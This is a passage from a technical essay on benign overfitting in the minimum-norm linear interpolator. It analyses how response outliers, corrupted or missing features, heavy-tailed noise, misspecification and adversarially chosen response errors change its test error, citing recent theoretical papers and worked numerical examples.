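The theorem also requires responses with mean zero and noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Werner's outliers violate the first condition because they shift the mean by qc. Outliers of a fixed size meet the second, but the upper bound uses a tail parameter instead of the variance. For rare, large outliers, that parameter can be well above their mean square, which makes the bound loose.

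A covariance that works well with ordinary noise can work badly with gross outliers. With the earlier 20 strong and 4,000 weak features, and five of the 50 responses 100 too high, the effective noise variance is 1,004 and the theorem's factor is 20/50 + 50/4,000, or about 0.41. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 410 for the error due to noise. A direct calculation with the ridge formula gives an excess error of about 480, far worse than the 29.9 for 5,000 independent features of equal variance, because the outliers distort the fit in the directions that carry the signal. With the same share of outliers, reducing the error due to noise in the strong directions to 1 would take about 20,000 training points.

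### Werner's correlated design

In the correlated design, where Σ is the identity plus 0.25 in every entry, the direction that weights all features equally has the largest variance, 1 + 0.25p, which is 1,251 at p = 5,000. The other 4,999 directions have variance 1. So r₀ is about 5, r₁ = R₁ = 4,999 and k* = 1, provided b is below about 100.

For q = 0.1 the theorem's noise term is

1,004 × (1/50 + 50/4,999) ≈ 30,

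compared with 1,004 × 50/5,000 ≈ 10 for independent features. The theorem leaves constant factors open, but with only one strong direction it is possible to average the cost directly, which gives about 28. Roughly 18 of this comes from the strong direction. That part does not shrink as p grows, because the variance of the strong direction grows in step with the number of weak ones. Adding features can therefore never bring the cost of these outliers below about 18, whereas with independent features it tends to zero.

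The table gives the expected total test error, including the noise in the test responses, at p = 5,000 for normal coefficients and an SNR of 5.

| Training data | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.8 | 25.3 |
| q = 0.1 | 33.9 | 53 |
| q = 0.25 | 48.1 | 92 |
| q = 0.5 | 74.4 | 164 |

Werner reports curves with the same shape as those for independent features, but with higher values. At p = 5,000, training on contaminated data gives considerably higher errors than training on clean data. The calculated values agree with this.

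Werner's correlated design is benign if judged by its covariance alone, because all three ratios vanish when n grows and p grows much faster. The excess error still does not approach zero. The bound on the signal part contains ‖β‖²λ₁, and λ₁ grows with p. Lecué and Shang point out that benign overfitting generally depends on both the coefficients and the eigenvalues, and that the part of the signal outside the strong directions must be small. With normal coefficients, the strong direction accounts for only 5 of the average signal variance of 25. The interpolator recovers nearly all of this 5 and about 1% of the remaining 20.

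Coefficients drawn uniformly between 1 and 2 give a very different result. They all have the same sign, so the signal rises and falls with the average of the features, and the strong direction carries about 225 of the signal variance of 272. At an SNR of 5 and q = 0.1, the interpolator's expected excess error is about 78, far below the zero predictor's 272. Even in the hardest case, an SNR of 0.1 with half the responses corrupted, it is slightly lower than the zero predictor's, at about 263. Here, unlike in the independent design, an exact fit to grossly contaminated responses predicts better than the zero predictor. However, it does little more than regress the response on the average feature. Least squares on that single variable would have an excess error of about 70 at an SNR of 5 and q = 0.1.

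### Making the strong direction stronger

Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derive the exact limit of the excess error for covariances with one strong direction, as n and p grow in a fixed ratio. For Werner's uniform coefficients, their formula gives a signal loss of about 47, which agrees with the calculation above. Their noise term is the same as for independent features. The error from estimating a single strong coefficient is of order 1/n, so it vanishes in their limit, but with 50 points it is the larger part of the error that outliers add.

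Li and Sonthalia also find that strengthening the direction can worsen the fit. Suppose the true coefficient vector has length one and points exactly along the strong direction, which has about γ times the variance of the others. If γ stays constant as p/n grows, the excess error settles at a positive value. If γ grows but more slowly than (p/n)², the excess error grows without bound, which they call catastrophic. The excess error vanishes only when γ grows faster than (p/n)².

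The reason is that the weak directions shrink the strong coefficient. What they remove from the signal has a variance of about

γ/(1 + γn/p)²,

which is largest at γ = p/n, where it is a quarter of p/n. But the signal's own variance at that point is about p/n. The interpolator has removed three quarters of the zero predictor's error, so "catastrophic" describes the growth of the absolute error, not a failure to learn.

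*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (2026) extends this kind of formula beyond linear regression to two-layer linear networks. According to the paper, networks trained from very small initial weights end up close to the minimum-norm solution, so they have the same limiting error.

### Features with a mean of 5

In the variant with a feature mean of 5, each feature equals 5 plus independent random variation with variance one. At p = 5,000, the points' coordinates along the direction of equal weights average about 354, with a standard deviation of 1. This coordinate is nearly constant across points, so its coefficient works as an intercept. Because the coordinate is so large, the coefficient can be small and adds almost nothing to the norm. The minimum-norm fit therefore predicts about 0.999 times the average training response at a typical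 new point, plus small contributions from the other directions.

*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) gives a formula that supports this reading. It applies when there are a few strong features with an arbitrary distribution and very many weak ones, and the weak parts of different data points are nearly perpendicular. If the only strong feature is a constant and the weak parts all have about the same length, the constant's coefficient converges to the mean response. The proof requires many more features than Werner's 5,000 (in Shamir's Gaussian example, p must grow faster than n³), so it confirms the mechanism but not the exact numbers.

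The mean response includes the average outlier over all points, qc. With outliers of 100 on 5, 12 or 25 of 50 points, this average is 10, 24 or 50. It shifts every prediction up by about that amount, which adds 100, 576 or 2,500 to the excess test error. The weak directions absorb only what remains of the outliers after subtracting this average, which adds about 9, 18 or 25 more.

The next table gives approximate excess errors for normal coefficients and σ² = 4.

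| Fraction q | Mean 0, p = 5 | Mean 0, p = 5,000 | Mean 5, p = 5 | Mean 5, p = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 131 | 30 | 220 | 129 |
| 0.25 | 290 | 44 | 800 | 614 |
| 0.5 | 585 | 70 | 2,790 | 2,540 |

Five features with a mean of 5 can already approximate an intercept almost perfectly, so the shift is present even in the smallest model, and additional features cannot remove it. At q = 0.5, the error with centred features falls by a factor of eight between p = 5 and p = 5,000, but with a feature mean of 5 it falls by less than a tenth. Werner found the same pattern, with the curves for contaminated responses staying near their small-p values after the peak.

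This result conflicts with Werner's own claim that uncentred features do not affect the shape of the interpolator's error curve, and with the conclusion that the interpolator is robust whether or not the features are centred. A constant error of 50 in every prediction is large when the true signal has a standard deviation of about 4.5.

Werner also found higher errors for clean data when the features have a mean of 5. This shift in the mean hardly changes the interpolator's expected excess error at p = 5,000, which rises from 19.8 to about 20.3. Larger noise could explain Werner's higher errors. If Werner set the SNR using the mean square of the signal instead of its variance, the signal term in the ratio would average 520 instead of 20, and the noise variance would be 26 times as large.

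Replacing σ² by σ² + qc² fails here because the features have a nonzero mean. At q = 0.1 it predicts an error of about 30, but the actual error is about 109. The argument for the rule relied on reversing the sign of a point's features, which changes their distribution when the mean is nonzero. The changes that fit different outliers then all push the intercept in the same direction.

Outliers of mixed sign would largely cancel. If each outlier were +100 or −100 with equal probability, the squared shift would average qc²/n, which is 20, 48 or 100 for the three fractions. The excess error at p = 5,000 would be about 50, 92 or 170, close to the values for the correlated design. At q = 0.5, the excess error would fall from about 590 at p = 5 to 170 at p = 5,000. With equal numbers of positive and negative outliers, the shift would be zero.

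An explicit intercept has the same weakness. Adding one in the centred design would raise the excess error at p = 5,000 and q = 0.1 from 30 to about 129. An analyst who does not know the true mean response must estimate it from the contaminated data, and the ordinary average includes the outliers.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Gross errors are often modelled as heavy-tailed noise, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. Lecué and Shang prove that benign overfitting does not depend on Gaussian tails. If the noise is independent of the features and has mean zero and slightly more than four finite moments, the excess error has the same rate as with Gaussian noise. The features need only about log n moments, but they must be symmetric and become independent after rescaling by the covariance.

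Sparse outliers of any size satisfy the moment condition if their signs balance. The condition depends on the ratio of the fourth root of the errors' mean fourth power to their standard deviation. If a fraction q of the errors are ±c and the rest are negligible, c cancels and the ratio is q^(−1/4), or about 1.8 at q = 0.1. The size of the outliers then affects the error only through the variance.

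The guarantee is weaker when the noise is heavy-tailed. The failure probability in Lecué and Shang's bound for this case includes a term 1/k*, which is small when there are many strong directions. In Werner's correlated design k* is 1, so the term equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

### When the true relationship is not linear

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues assumes a well-specified model, in which the average response at each x is a linear function of x. Shamir shows that without this assumption, overfitting is generally not benign, even if the covariance meets the theorem's conditions.

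The interpolator fits the strong features by weighted least squares, weighting each point by one over the squared length of its weak-feature vector. Points with shorter vectors count for more because fitting them through the weak features requires larger coefficients. If the model is linear, any such weights give the same coefficients in the limit, but otherwise different weights give different lines.

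In Shamir's example, a single strong feature x₁ is uniform between −a and a, the response is exp(x₁), and the weak features have a variance proportional to the response. When a = 1, the best linear predictor has a coefficient of about 1.10 on x₁, but as the amount of data grows, the interpolator's coefficient converges to zero and its excess error converges to about 0.41.

This failure occurs only when the total length of the weak features varies from point to point in a way that depends on the strong ones. In Werner's clean designs with p = 5,000, the lengths are nearly equal and the model is linear. Response outliers that are independent of the features do not change that, because they only add a constant to the average response. Li and Sonthalia find another failure in a model with one strong direction. If the response depends on the strong and weak parts of the features with different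 coefficients, overfitting is never benign in their model, however strong the direction is.

### Other norms and other feature distributions

Some training methods lead to exact fits that minimise a norm other than the Euclidean one. The ℓ_m norm of b is the m-th root of the sum of |bⱼ|^m, and m = 2 gives the Euclidean length. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gave sufficient conditions for benign overfitting with an arbitrary norm, but only for Gaussian features. Two papers from autumn 2026 remove the Gaussian restriction for a wide range of norms.

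In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove benign overfitting for every m > 1 when the features are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Suppose a small, fixed set of features carries the signal and N weak features of variance s² absorb the noise. For the Euclidean norm, their conditions are that Ns² is much smaller than n and n is much smaller than N, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues. In the example at the start of this section, Ns² = 4, n = 50 and N = 4,000. The number of weak features required rises steeply as m approaches 1. For n = 50, N must be far above 350 at m = 1.5 and far above two billion at m = 1.1.

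*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) weakens the assumptions on the tails. For ℓ_m norms with m between 1 and 2, four finite moments of the noise are enough, and the features need a limited number of finite moments, which increases as m approaches 1. At m = 2, the paper's conditions coincide with the known necessary and sufficient ones.

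They also review a trade-off that matters for sparse signals such as Werner's. Norms with m near 1 are better at finding a few relevant features but worse at keeping fitted noise from affecting predictions. With one relevant feature among n² Gaussian features, the error falls almost as fast as σ²/n when m is slightly above 1, but only as fast as σ²/log n when m = 1.

At m = 1, the distribution of the features can determine whether the error tends to zero. With Gaussian features and a suitable covariance, the error of the minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator does so, though slowly. Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian features with random signs, keeping the same covariance, and show that for some choice of noise the error is at least σ²(log n)/9 with probability at least one fifth. Their proof uses more than 2n·2ⁿ features, or about 10¹⁷ for 50 points, so that every possible pattern of signs occurs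 among the weak features. The ℓ₁ norm needed to fit a set of residuals is then proportional to the largest of them, so the strong coefficient takes the value that minimises the largest residual.

No criterion is more sensitive to outliers. If the true coefficients are zero and one response is 100 while the others are close to zero, the strong coefficient moves to about 50 or −50 and the excess error is about 2,500, however many clean points there are. The minimum-Euclidean-norm interpolator would average over the points instead, so with n = 50 its strong coefficient would move by about 2 and its excess error would be about 4.

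## Why do outliers in the features do less harm?

When p is much larger than n, gross errors in the features barely change the minimum-norm interpolator's test error. Adding 100 to a tenth of a row's cells makes the row about 32 times longer, so tiny coefficients can fit its response, which is still correct. With fewer features than points, the same errors can multiply the test error several times. Small errors spread over all the features act more like a ridge penalty.

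### Long rows need tiny weights

Werner contaminates the features in 5, 12 or 25 of the 50 training rows. For independent, centred features, Werner finds that the interpolator's test-error curves resemble those for clean data, and concludes that feature contamination affects its performance "only marginally". The same contamination greatly delays the point at which Huber fits reach zero training error.

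The coefficients β̂ = XᵀK⁻¹y are a weighted sum of the training rows, with the entries of K⁻¹y as the weights. If the rows are nearly perpendicular, K is nearly diagonal, so row i has a weight of about yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖² and contributes a vector of length about |yᵢ|/‖xᵢ‖ to the coefficients. An unusually large response therefore increases a row's contribution, while unusually large features reduce it.

A clean row has a squared length of about p. In a corrupted row, p/10 cells contain an extra 100, which adds 10,000 × p/10 = 1,000p and brings the squared length to about 1,001p. A corrupted row therefore contributes about 1/√1,001, or 1/32, as much as a clean row with the same response. At p = 5,000 and with a typical clean response of 4.9, the corrupted row's contribution has a length of about 0.002 and the clean row's about 0.07.

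The corrupted rows are not quite perpendicular to each other, because all the errors are positive and some fall in the same columns. Two corrupted rows share p/100 corrupted columns on average, so their inner product is about 100p and the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.1. This overlap is too small to make the weights large. The part of K for the corrupted rows has eigenvalues of about 901p or more when p is large, so these rows together contribute at most about a thirtieth of what clean rows with the same responses could.

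### Why the harm has a limit

An exact fit must satisfy xᵢᵀb = yᵢ for every row, and dividing both sides by the same number does not change this condition. Dividing a corrupted row and its response by 32 gives a row of ordinary length with a response of about 0.15 instead of 4.9. A row with gross feature errors is therefore equivalent to an ordinary data point whose response is close to zero. This implied response is wrong by only about as much as the signal varies, and larger feature errors bring it closer to zero. A response outlier of 100 has an error about 20 times as large, and its harm grows with its size.

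The cost of m corrupted rows follows from the earlier formulas. Each corrupted row forces the coefficients to be nearly zero along one direction. The signal along these m directions, which averages ‖β‖²m/p for normal coefficients, is lost. It also acts as extra noise in the clean rows, by the substitution that Hastie and colleagues prove for signal from unobserved features. The fit then has n − m clean rows and p − m remaining directions, so for p > n + 1

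expected excess test error ≈ ‖β‖²(1 − (n − m)/p) + (σ² + ‖β‖²m/p) · (n − m)/(p − n − 1).

If the analyst deleted the m rows instead, the first term would be the same and the second would be σ²(n − m)/(p − n + m − 1). When p is much larger than n, this is close to the second term with the rows kept. A minimum-norm fit with many spare features already predicts nearly zero in any new direction, so a corrupted row that forces it to do so changes little.

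The table gives expected excess errors for the running example, with n = 50, ‖β‖² = 20 and σ² = 4. The zero predictor has an error of 20.

| Features p | Clean data | 5 rows corrupted | 5 rows deleted | 25 rows corrupted | 25 rows deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 14.6 |
| 60 | 25.6 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 45.9 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 16.4 |
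| 500 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| 5,000 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |

At p = 60, corrupting half of the rows raises the error from 25.6 to 45.9, while five response outliers of 100 raise it to 5,581. Corrupting rows does more harm than deleting them at this p because corrupted rows still count towards the interpolation threshold, so the error still peaks at p = n = 50. Deleting 25 rows would move the peak to p = 25, further from p = 60.

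At p = 5,000, even 25 corrupted rows change the error by less than 0.1, but only because the fit to the clean data already captures almost none of the signal.

### With fewer features than points, the same rows dominate

When p < n, some residuals must remain, and row length affects which ones. Multiplying a row and its response by 32 multiplies its squared residual by about 1,000, so the corrupted rows carry more weight in the fit. Such rows have high leverage, meaning that their fitted values depend almost entirely on their own responses.

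A regression with a single feature shows how strong this effect is. Suppose there are 50 points, the feature has variance 1 and the true coefficient is 1. The least-squares coefficient is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ², which is about 50/50 = 1 for clean data. Adding 100 to one feature value raises the denominator to about 10,050 but leaves the average numerator at about 50, so the coefficient falls to about 0.005.

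Werner's design is milder because it leaves most cells in a row intact. With 20 features, each corrupted row has two bad cells, and it forces the sum of those two coefficients towards zero. Five such rows usually restrict the coefficients along five of the 20 directions. In general, if the corruption restricts r directions and s ≤ p < n − 1, the expected excess error is about

‖β‖²r/p + (σ² + ‖β‖²r/p) · (p − r)/(n − p − 1).

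This formula gives the values at p = 20 and 40 in the table. At p = 20, where the clean fit has its lowest error, five corrupted rows more than triple the error. With 25 corrupted rows, the fit is hardly better than predicting zero. Werner's conclusion that the effect is marginal therefore holds for large p but not for the best small model. The scale of the plots could again hide the difference.

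At p = 5, Werner's rule rounds half a cell down to zero, so the smallest model has no feature contamination. Below the threshold, feature contamination does affect the coefficient errors. At high SNRs, Werner finds a local minimum at p = 20 with clean data but at p = 30 or 40 with contaminated features, a shift the formula does not explain.

### Small, shared and double errors

The interpolator does not ignore a row whose feature errors are small. If c is the amount added to a tenth of the cells, the row's squared length is (1 + 0.1c²)p, which is 1.9p at c = 3 and 11p at c = 10. Measured against the corrupted features, the response has an error with mean square σ² + 0.1c²‖β‖². After rescaling the row to ordinary length, this becomes

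(σ² + 0.1c²‖β‖²)/(1 + 0.1c²),

which is 4 for a clean row in the running example, 11.6 at c = 3 and almost 20 at c = 100. Small errors thus have more influence per unit of size than large ones, but they do less total harm when the SNR is above 1.

The argument also changes if the errors are in the same columns of every corrupted row. Subtracting one corrupted row from another then cancels the errors, so the differences between these rows are still accurate. The fit loses only one direction, however many rows are corrupted, so the corrupted rows are still useful. At p = 20, the expected excess error would be about 4.3 instead of 9.6 or 19.6.

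But a shared direction is harmful if it carries most of the signal. All of Werner's errors are positive, so every corrupted row points partly along the direction that weights all features equally. Together, 25 such rows cover about 74% of that direction's squared length. This direction carries most of the signal in the correlated design with uniform coefficients. For that design, with p = 5,000 and an SNR of 5, an approximate calculation gives an excess error of about 80 with 25 corrupted rows, compared with about 50 for clean data. With normal coefficients, the error rises only from about 20 to 21. Werner describes the errors in this design without distinguishing between the two kinds of contamination.

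A response outlier of ordinary size does little harm in a row with corrupted features. At p = 5,000, an outlier of 100 adds about 2 to the expected excess error in a clean row but only about 0.002 in a corrupted row, where it would have to be about 3,200 to do as much harm. When p > n, the harm depends on the size of the response error relative to the length of the row, so long rows don't protect against response errors that are proportionally larger.

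### Small errors in every feature

Measurement error typically affects every cell a little. Suppose the analyst observes X + A instead of X, where the entries of A are independent with mean zero and variance ν². For fixed coefficients b, averaging the squared error over A gives

E‖y − (X + A)b‖² = ‖y − Xb‖² + nν²‖b‖².

The cross term vanishes because A has mean zero. The last term is a ridge penalty with λ = ν². Large coefficients magnify the measurement error, so minimising the average squared error favours small ones.

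However, the interpolator fits the one noise matrix that occurred rather than minimising this average. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) explains why this matters near the threshold. The noise matrix A penalises a coefficient vector b through ‖Ab‖², and when p is close to n, A has singular values close to zero. In the corresponding directions, the penalty is so weak that the coefficients can become very large, which produces the peak in test error.

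For independent Gaussian features, the earlier formulas give the cost at clean new points. A regression on the noisy features estimates β/(1 + ν²) instead of β, and the part of the signal that the noisy features cannot explain, ‖β‖²ν²/(1 + ν²), adds to the response noise. For p > n + 1, the expected excess error is

‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + ‖β‖²(n/p)(ν²/(1 + ν²))² + [σ² + ‖β‖²ν²/(1 + ν²)]/(1 + ν²) · n/(p − n − 1).

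If the measurement error has the same variance as the features (ν² = 1), the running example's error rises from 25.6 to 46.4 at p = 60 and from 14.1 to 19.6 at p = 100, but only from 19.8 to 19.9 at p = 5,000. With ν² = 100, the error at p = 60 is 21.0, below the clean value of 25.6, but only because the noise shrinks the fit almost to zero.

Kausik and colleagues study data with a different structure. Their true inputs lie in a subspace of fixed low dimension, while the noise affects every feature. The responses are exact, and the test inputs are noisy too. If the signal in the training inputs is strong but its total squared size grows more slowly than n, their formulas simplify to a test error of about

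ν²‖β‖² · n/(n − p) for p < n, and ν²‖β‖² · p/(p − n) for p > n,

where ν² is the noise variance in each test feature and β lies in the subspace. The error has a peak at p = n. Beyond it, the error falls towards ν²‖β‖², which is what the true coefficients would give on noisy inputs. The relative excess over that value is n/(p − n), or 100% at p = 2n and 1% at p = 101n. So in this setting the interpolator approaches a useful predictor, whereas in Werner's independent design it approaches the zero predictor. The reason is that a few strong directions carry the whole signal.

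Kausik and colleagues tested their theory by training linear models on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, and testing them on CIFAR and two other image collections. After projecting the images onto their 25 to 150 strongest directions, they found that predicted and measured errors differed by less than 1% on average. The peak appeared on all three collections. They use "double descent" for any curve with a local maximum, a looser definition that Werner's curves for contaminated responses would also meet.

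Choosing the best level of training noise does not remove the peak. Sonthalia and Nadakuditi had already found in *Training Data Size Induced Double Descent for Denoising Feedforward Neural Networks* that the best SNR in training is lower than the SNR in testing, and that the ratio of the two itself follows a double descent curve. Kausik and colleagues show that if p > n, adding noisy copies of the same images can increase the test error, because it brings n closer to p.

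### Noise features and noise observations

Features unrelated to the response also act like a ridge penalty, as in the earlier example with 4,000 weak features. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) proves that adding q noise features, each with variance λ/q, has the same effect as ridge regression when q is large. The paper quotes Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, who called this an "arguably bizarre but viable regularization strategy". *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) finds that the fit's performance converges to that of the best ridge regression if the analyst tunes the variance of the noise features.

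Naturally occurring noise features do not have a tuned variance, so Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, study noise features with the same variance as the relevant ones, as in Werner's independent design. They prove that the coefficients of the s relevant features approach those of a ridge regression with nλ = p − s. At p = 5,000 and s = 20, this penalty is 4,980, which explains why the fit keeps only about 1% of each relevant coefficient.

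In simulations with 50 data points, the number of relevant features determined which model size gave the lowest error. The best model had fewer features than data points when 25 features were relevant, and more features than data points when 75 were.

Ullah and Welsh also add noise observations, which are data points with random features and a response of zero. If p is fixed, these observations also shrink the coefficients, with a penalty nλ roughly equal to the number of noise observations. The test error again peaks where the number of observations equals the number of features, and again converges to the zero predictor's error. Because it converges when there are more observations than features, Ullah and Welsh argue that shrinkage, rather than overparameterisation itself, causes double descent.

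Each of Werner's corrupted rows is nearly equivalent to one such noise observation when p > n, but to about 1,000 of them under least squares when p < n. This is why a few corrupted rows can do so much damage when p < n.

A moderate number of noise observations can improve predictions, but too many shrink the coefficients too far. For s = 20 independent features with ‖β‖² = 20 and σ² = 4, the best total penalty is sσ²/‖β‖² = 4, which about four noise observations provide. With more than that, the best additional ridge penalty is negative.

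### Missing features and corrected fits

Analysts often fill a missing cell with zero or with the feature's mean, which is the same thing for centred features. If each cell is missing independently with probability h, the average squared error over the missing cells is approximately

‖y − (1 − h)Xb‖² + nh(1 − h)‖b‖²

for features with variance one. In terms of the rescaled coefficients (1 − h)b, this is ridge regression with λ = h/(1 − h), or about 0.11 when 10% of the cells are missing. Ayme, Boyer and colleagues (2023), in *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models*, prove that the bias from filling in zeros is bounded by a ridge bias that vanishes in high dimension. They recommend fitting the filled-in data by averaged stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients from one data point at a time and averages the results. For that method, they show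 that the imputation does little harm once the number of features is much larger than √n.

Real data can show double descent even when some missing values have been filled in. Ullah and Welsh predicted the grain length of 332 rice samples from up to 1,867 genetic markers. Each marker had at most 5% of its values missing, and they replaced these with the marker's mean. Over 100 random splits into 300 training and 32 test samples, the average test error was lowest with more markers than training samples. The error dropped noticeably just after the 800th marker, where the model gained a marker already known to be associated with grain length. The second descent in these data therefore came partly from new signal, which Werner's additional features cannot provide.

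Park and Lee (2025), in *Overparametrized linear regression with noisy and missing data*, propose a corrected minimum-norm interpolator for noisy or missing features and a robust version for outliers in the responses, instead of relying on this implicit shrinkage. They derive risk bounds that extend the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, and in their simulations the new estimators predict more accurately than conventional ones. According to Werner, the extended bounds cover additive feature errors with mean zero and cells missing completely at random. Werner's own feature errors are all +100, so they do not meet the mean-zero condition.

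## What if the corruption depends on the features?

Response errors that depend on the features can imitate a real effect, and the minimum-norm interpolator then learns part of that false effect. With 5,000 independent features, an adversary who knows X can do only about a fifth more harm than randomly placed errors of the same total size. With one strong direction, the adversary can do about 30 times as much harm as randomly placed errors. For Gaussian features with enough weak directions, a general limit on the harm still holds, and it grows with the mean square of the errors.

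### A bound for any response errors

Let e = ε + a again be the vector of all response errors. So far the outliers in it have been independent of X. Chinot and Lerasle (2020), in *On the robustness of the minimim ℓ2 interpolator*, allow e to be anything, including errors that an adversary chooses after seeing every feature. Their conditions concern only the features. The rows of X must be independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ, with p ≥ n and the rank of Σ above n. There must also be many weak directions. Write

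T_k = λ_k + λ_{k+1} + … + λ_p

for the total variance from the k-th strongest direction onwards, and let k* be the first k at which T_k/λ_k reaches a certain constant multiple of n. This k* plays the same role as the split index of Bartlett and colleagues, and it must be no larger than j, a fixed fraction of n. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in n,

excess test error ≤ constant × max(‖β‖²T_j/n, ‖e‖²/n).

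The proof starts from a simple identity. An exact fit repeats the errors at the training points, so its average squared deviation from the truth there is

(1/n) Σ (xᵢᵀ(β̂ − β))² = ‖e‖²/n.

The excess test error is the same average over new points. If the two averages were always close, the bound would follow at once, but when p > n they can differ enormously, because β̂ − β can have a long part in the null space of X, which affects only new predictions. Chinot and Lerasle rule this out in two steps:

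- The difference β̂ − β cannot be too long. It consists of the missing signal, which is no longer than β, and X⁺e, which is no longer than ‖e‖ divided by the smallest singular value of X. The weak directions keep that singular value above √T_k*/4.
- For every vector v up to that length, either its test error is already below about ‖v‖²T_j/n, or its average over the training points is at least half its average over new points. In the second case the identity limits the excess test error to 2‖e‖²/n.

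Neither step uses the distribution of e, so the bound also covers responses that are not a linear function of the features, with the misfit counted as error. In Shamir's example, the features are not Gaussian and the response is exp(x₁). The misfit has a mean square of about 1.41, well above the interpolator's excess error of 0.41.

The bound's usefulness depends on the covariance. The figures here are for the running example with five outliers of 100. With 20 strong features and 4,000 weak ones of variance 0.001, the signal term is 20 × 4/50 = 1.6 and the second term is 1,004 (if j exceeds 20), compared with an error of about 480 when the outliers were independent. With 5,000 independent features, the signal term is about 20 × 5,000/50 = 2,000, a hundred times the zero predictor's error, while the interpolator's actual error was 29.9. The signal term is useful only if the total variance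 of the weak directions is well below n.

With ordinary Gaussian noise, the second term is about σ² and doesn't vanish as n grows, unlike the noise term in Bartlett and colleagues' bound. Chinot and Lerasle attribute this to their bound holding with very high probability, since no method can guarantee a better rate at that confidence level.

### When the bound is tight

Chinot and Lerasle also prove a lower bound for errors that are independent of X and large compared with the signal. Let k̄ be the first k, from k* onwards, at which T_k has dropped to a small fixed fraction of T_k*. The excess test error is then at least a constant times

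‖e‖²/max(n, k̄).

The 2020 text has the smaller of n and k̄ here, but its proof gives the larger, and comparison with the exact formula supports the larger too. For 5,000 independent features, k̄ is close to 5,000, so the lower bound is of order 50,200/5,000 ≈ 10. This agrees with the corruption error of 10.1. Dividing by n = 50 instead would give about 1,000.

If errors dominate the signal and k̄ is at most a constant multiple of n, the upper and lower bounds match up to constants, so independent errors do about as much harm as any errors of the same length could. The condition on k̄ holds when p is proportional to n. It can also hold when p is far larger, if roughly n of the weak directions hold nearly all of the weak variance. If the weak variance is spread over many more than n directions, as benign overfitting requires, there is a gap between the bounds, and an adversary may be able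 to do more harm than independent errors.

### The worst direction at p = 5,000

Suppose an adversary can add any vector a with ‖a‖² = 50,000, the same sum of squares as five outliers of 100. For independent features the corruption error is aᵀK⁻¹a, which averages 50,000/4,949 ≈ 10.1 over all directions of a. The worst a points along the eigenvector of K with the smallest eigenvalue, which is about (√5,000 − √50)² ≈ 4,050, and gives an error of 50,000/4,050 ≈ 12.3. The worst case is only about 1.2 times the average because the training points are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so no eigenvalue of K is much smaller than the rest. This ratio rises with fewer features, to about 1.9 at p = 500 and about 5 at p = 100.

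The adversary's best strategy is to fake an effect, but at p = 5,000 the interpolator loses about 99% of a fake effect, for the same reason that it loses 99% of the real one.

Werner's correlated design is different because its strong direction has a variance of 1,251. Each point's coordinate along that direction is √1,251 gᵢ, where gᵢ is standard normal. If the adversary adds aᵢ = √1,000 gᵢ to each response, the total is again about 50,000. This corruption is indistinguishable in the data from a real effect of the average feature with a variance of 1,000.

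The weak directions act as a ridge penalty of about 4,999. The sum of squares along the strong direction is about 1,251 × 50 = 62,550. The fit therefore assigns a share

62,550/(62,550 + 4,999) ≈ 0.926

of the false effect to the strong direction and carries it over to new points, where it costs 0.926² × 1,000, or about 860. Independent outliers with the same total cost about 28. If the fit accepted the whole false effect, the cost would be ‖a‖²/n = 1,000.

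That figure is a limit only up to the constant in the theorem. With the 20 strong and 4,000 weak features, the worst direction gives about 2,800. Fifty points cover 20 dimensions unevenly. Along the least covered combination of strong features, the sum of squares is only about 8 instead of 50, so a modest corruption there produces a large false coefficient.

### Altering only a few responses

The adversary in this calculation changes every response, most of them by a moderate amount. Real contamination more often affects a few. In the correlated design, the false coefficient is roughly proportional to Σgᵢaᵢ, so an adversary limited to m responses should pick the points that lie furthest out along the strong direction. The cost is then about 860 times the share of Σgᵢ² that those points hold, plus a few units from the weak directions. The total is ‖a‖² = 50,000 in every row:

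| Responses altered | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| all 50 | 860 |
| 25 | 790 |
| 5 | 370 |
| 1 | 120 |

Corrupting even one well-chosen response does about four times as much harm as corrupting five random ones. An adversary who must follow Werner's rule of adding exactly 100 to five responses, but may choose which five, would pick the points with the largest gᵢ and cause an error of about 260 instead of 28. Werner's results for randomly placed outliers therefore have little bearing on outliers that cluster at one end of a strong direction, as they would if a sensor failed mainly at high readings.

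Bounds in terms of ‖e‖² do not distinguish one huge error from many small ones. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, count the altered labels instead. Their adversary sees the inputs and changes up to m of n labels by a bounded amount. The learner then picks a neural network at random from all those that fit the resulting labels to within a tolerance. If a much smaller network could represent the true function, the probability that the chosen network's prediction at a new point is off by more than the tolerance is at most of order W(wD + m)d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Here W and D are the width and depth of the large network, and w and d those of the small one. This probability does not depend on how far off the wrong predictions are, so it can be small even when the mean squared error is large.

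Adding whole data points gives an adversary more power than editing responses. According to *The poison of dimensionality* (2024), an adversary can steer a linear model to any coefficients once the number of features reaches 169 times the squared ratio of honest to poisoned points, even if training clips gradients or takes their geometric median. With nine honest points for each poisoned one, that is about 13,700 features. The poisoned feature vectors can come from the same distribution as the honest ones, so inspecting the features would not reveal them.

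### Other norms, and a limit for every method

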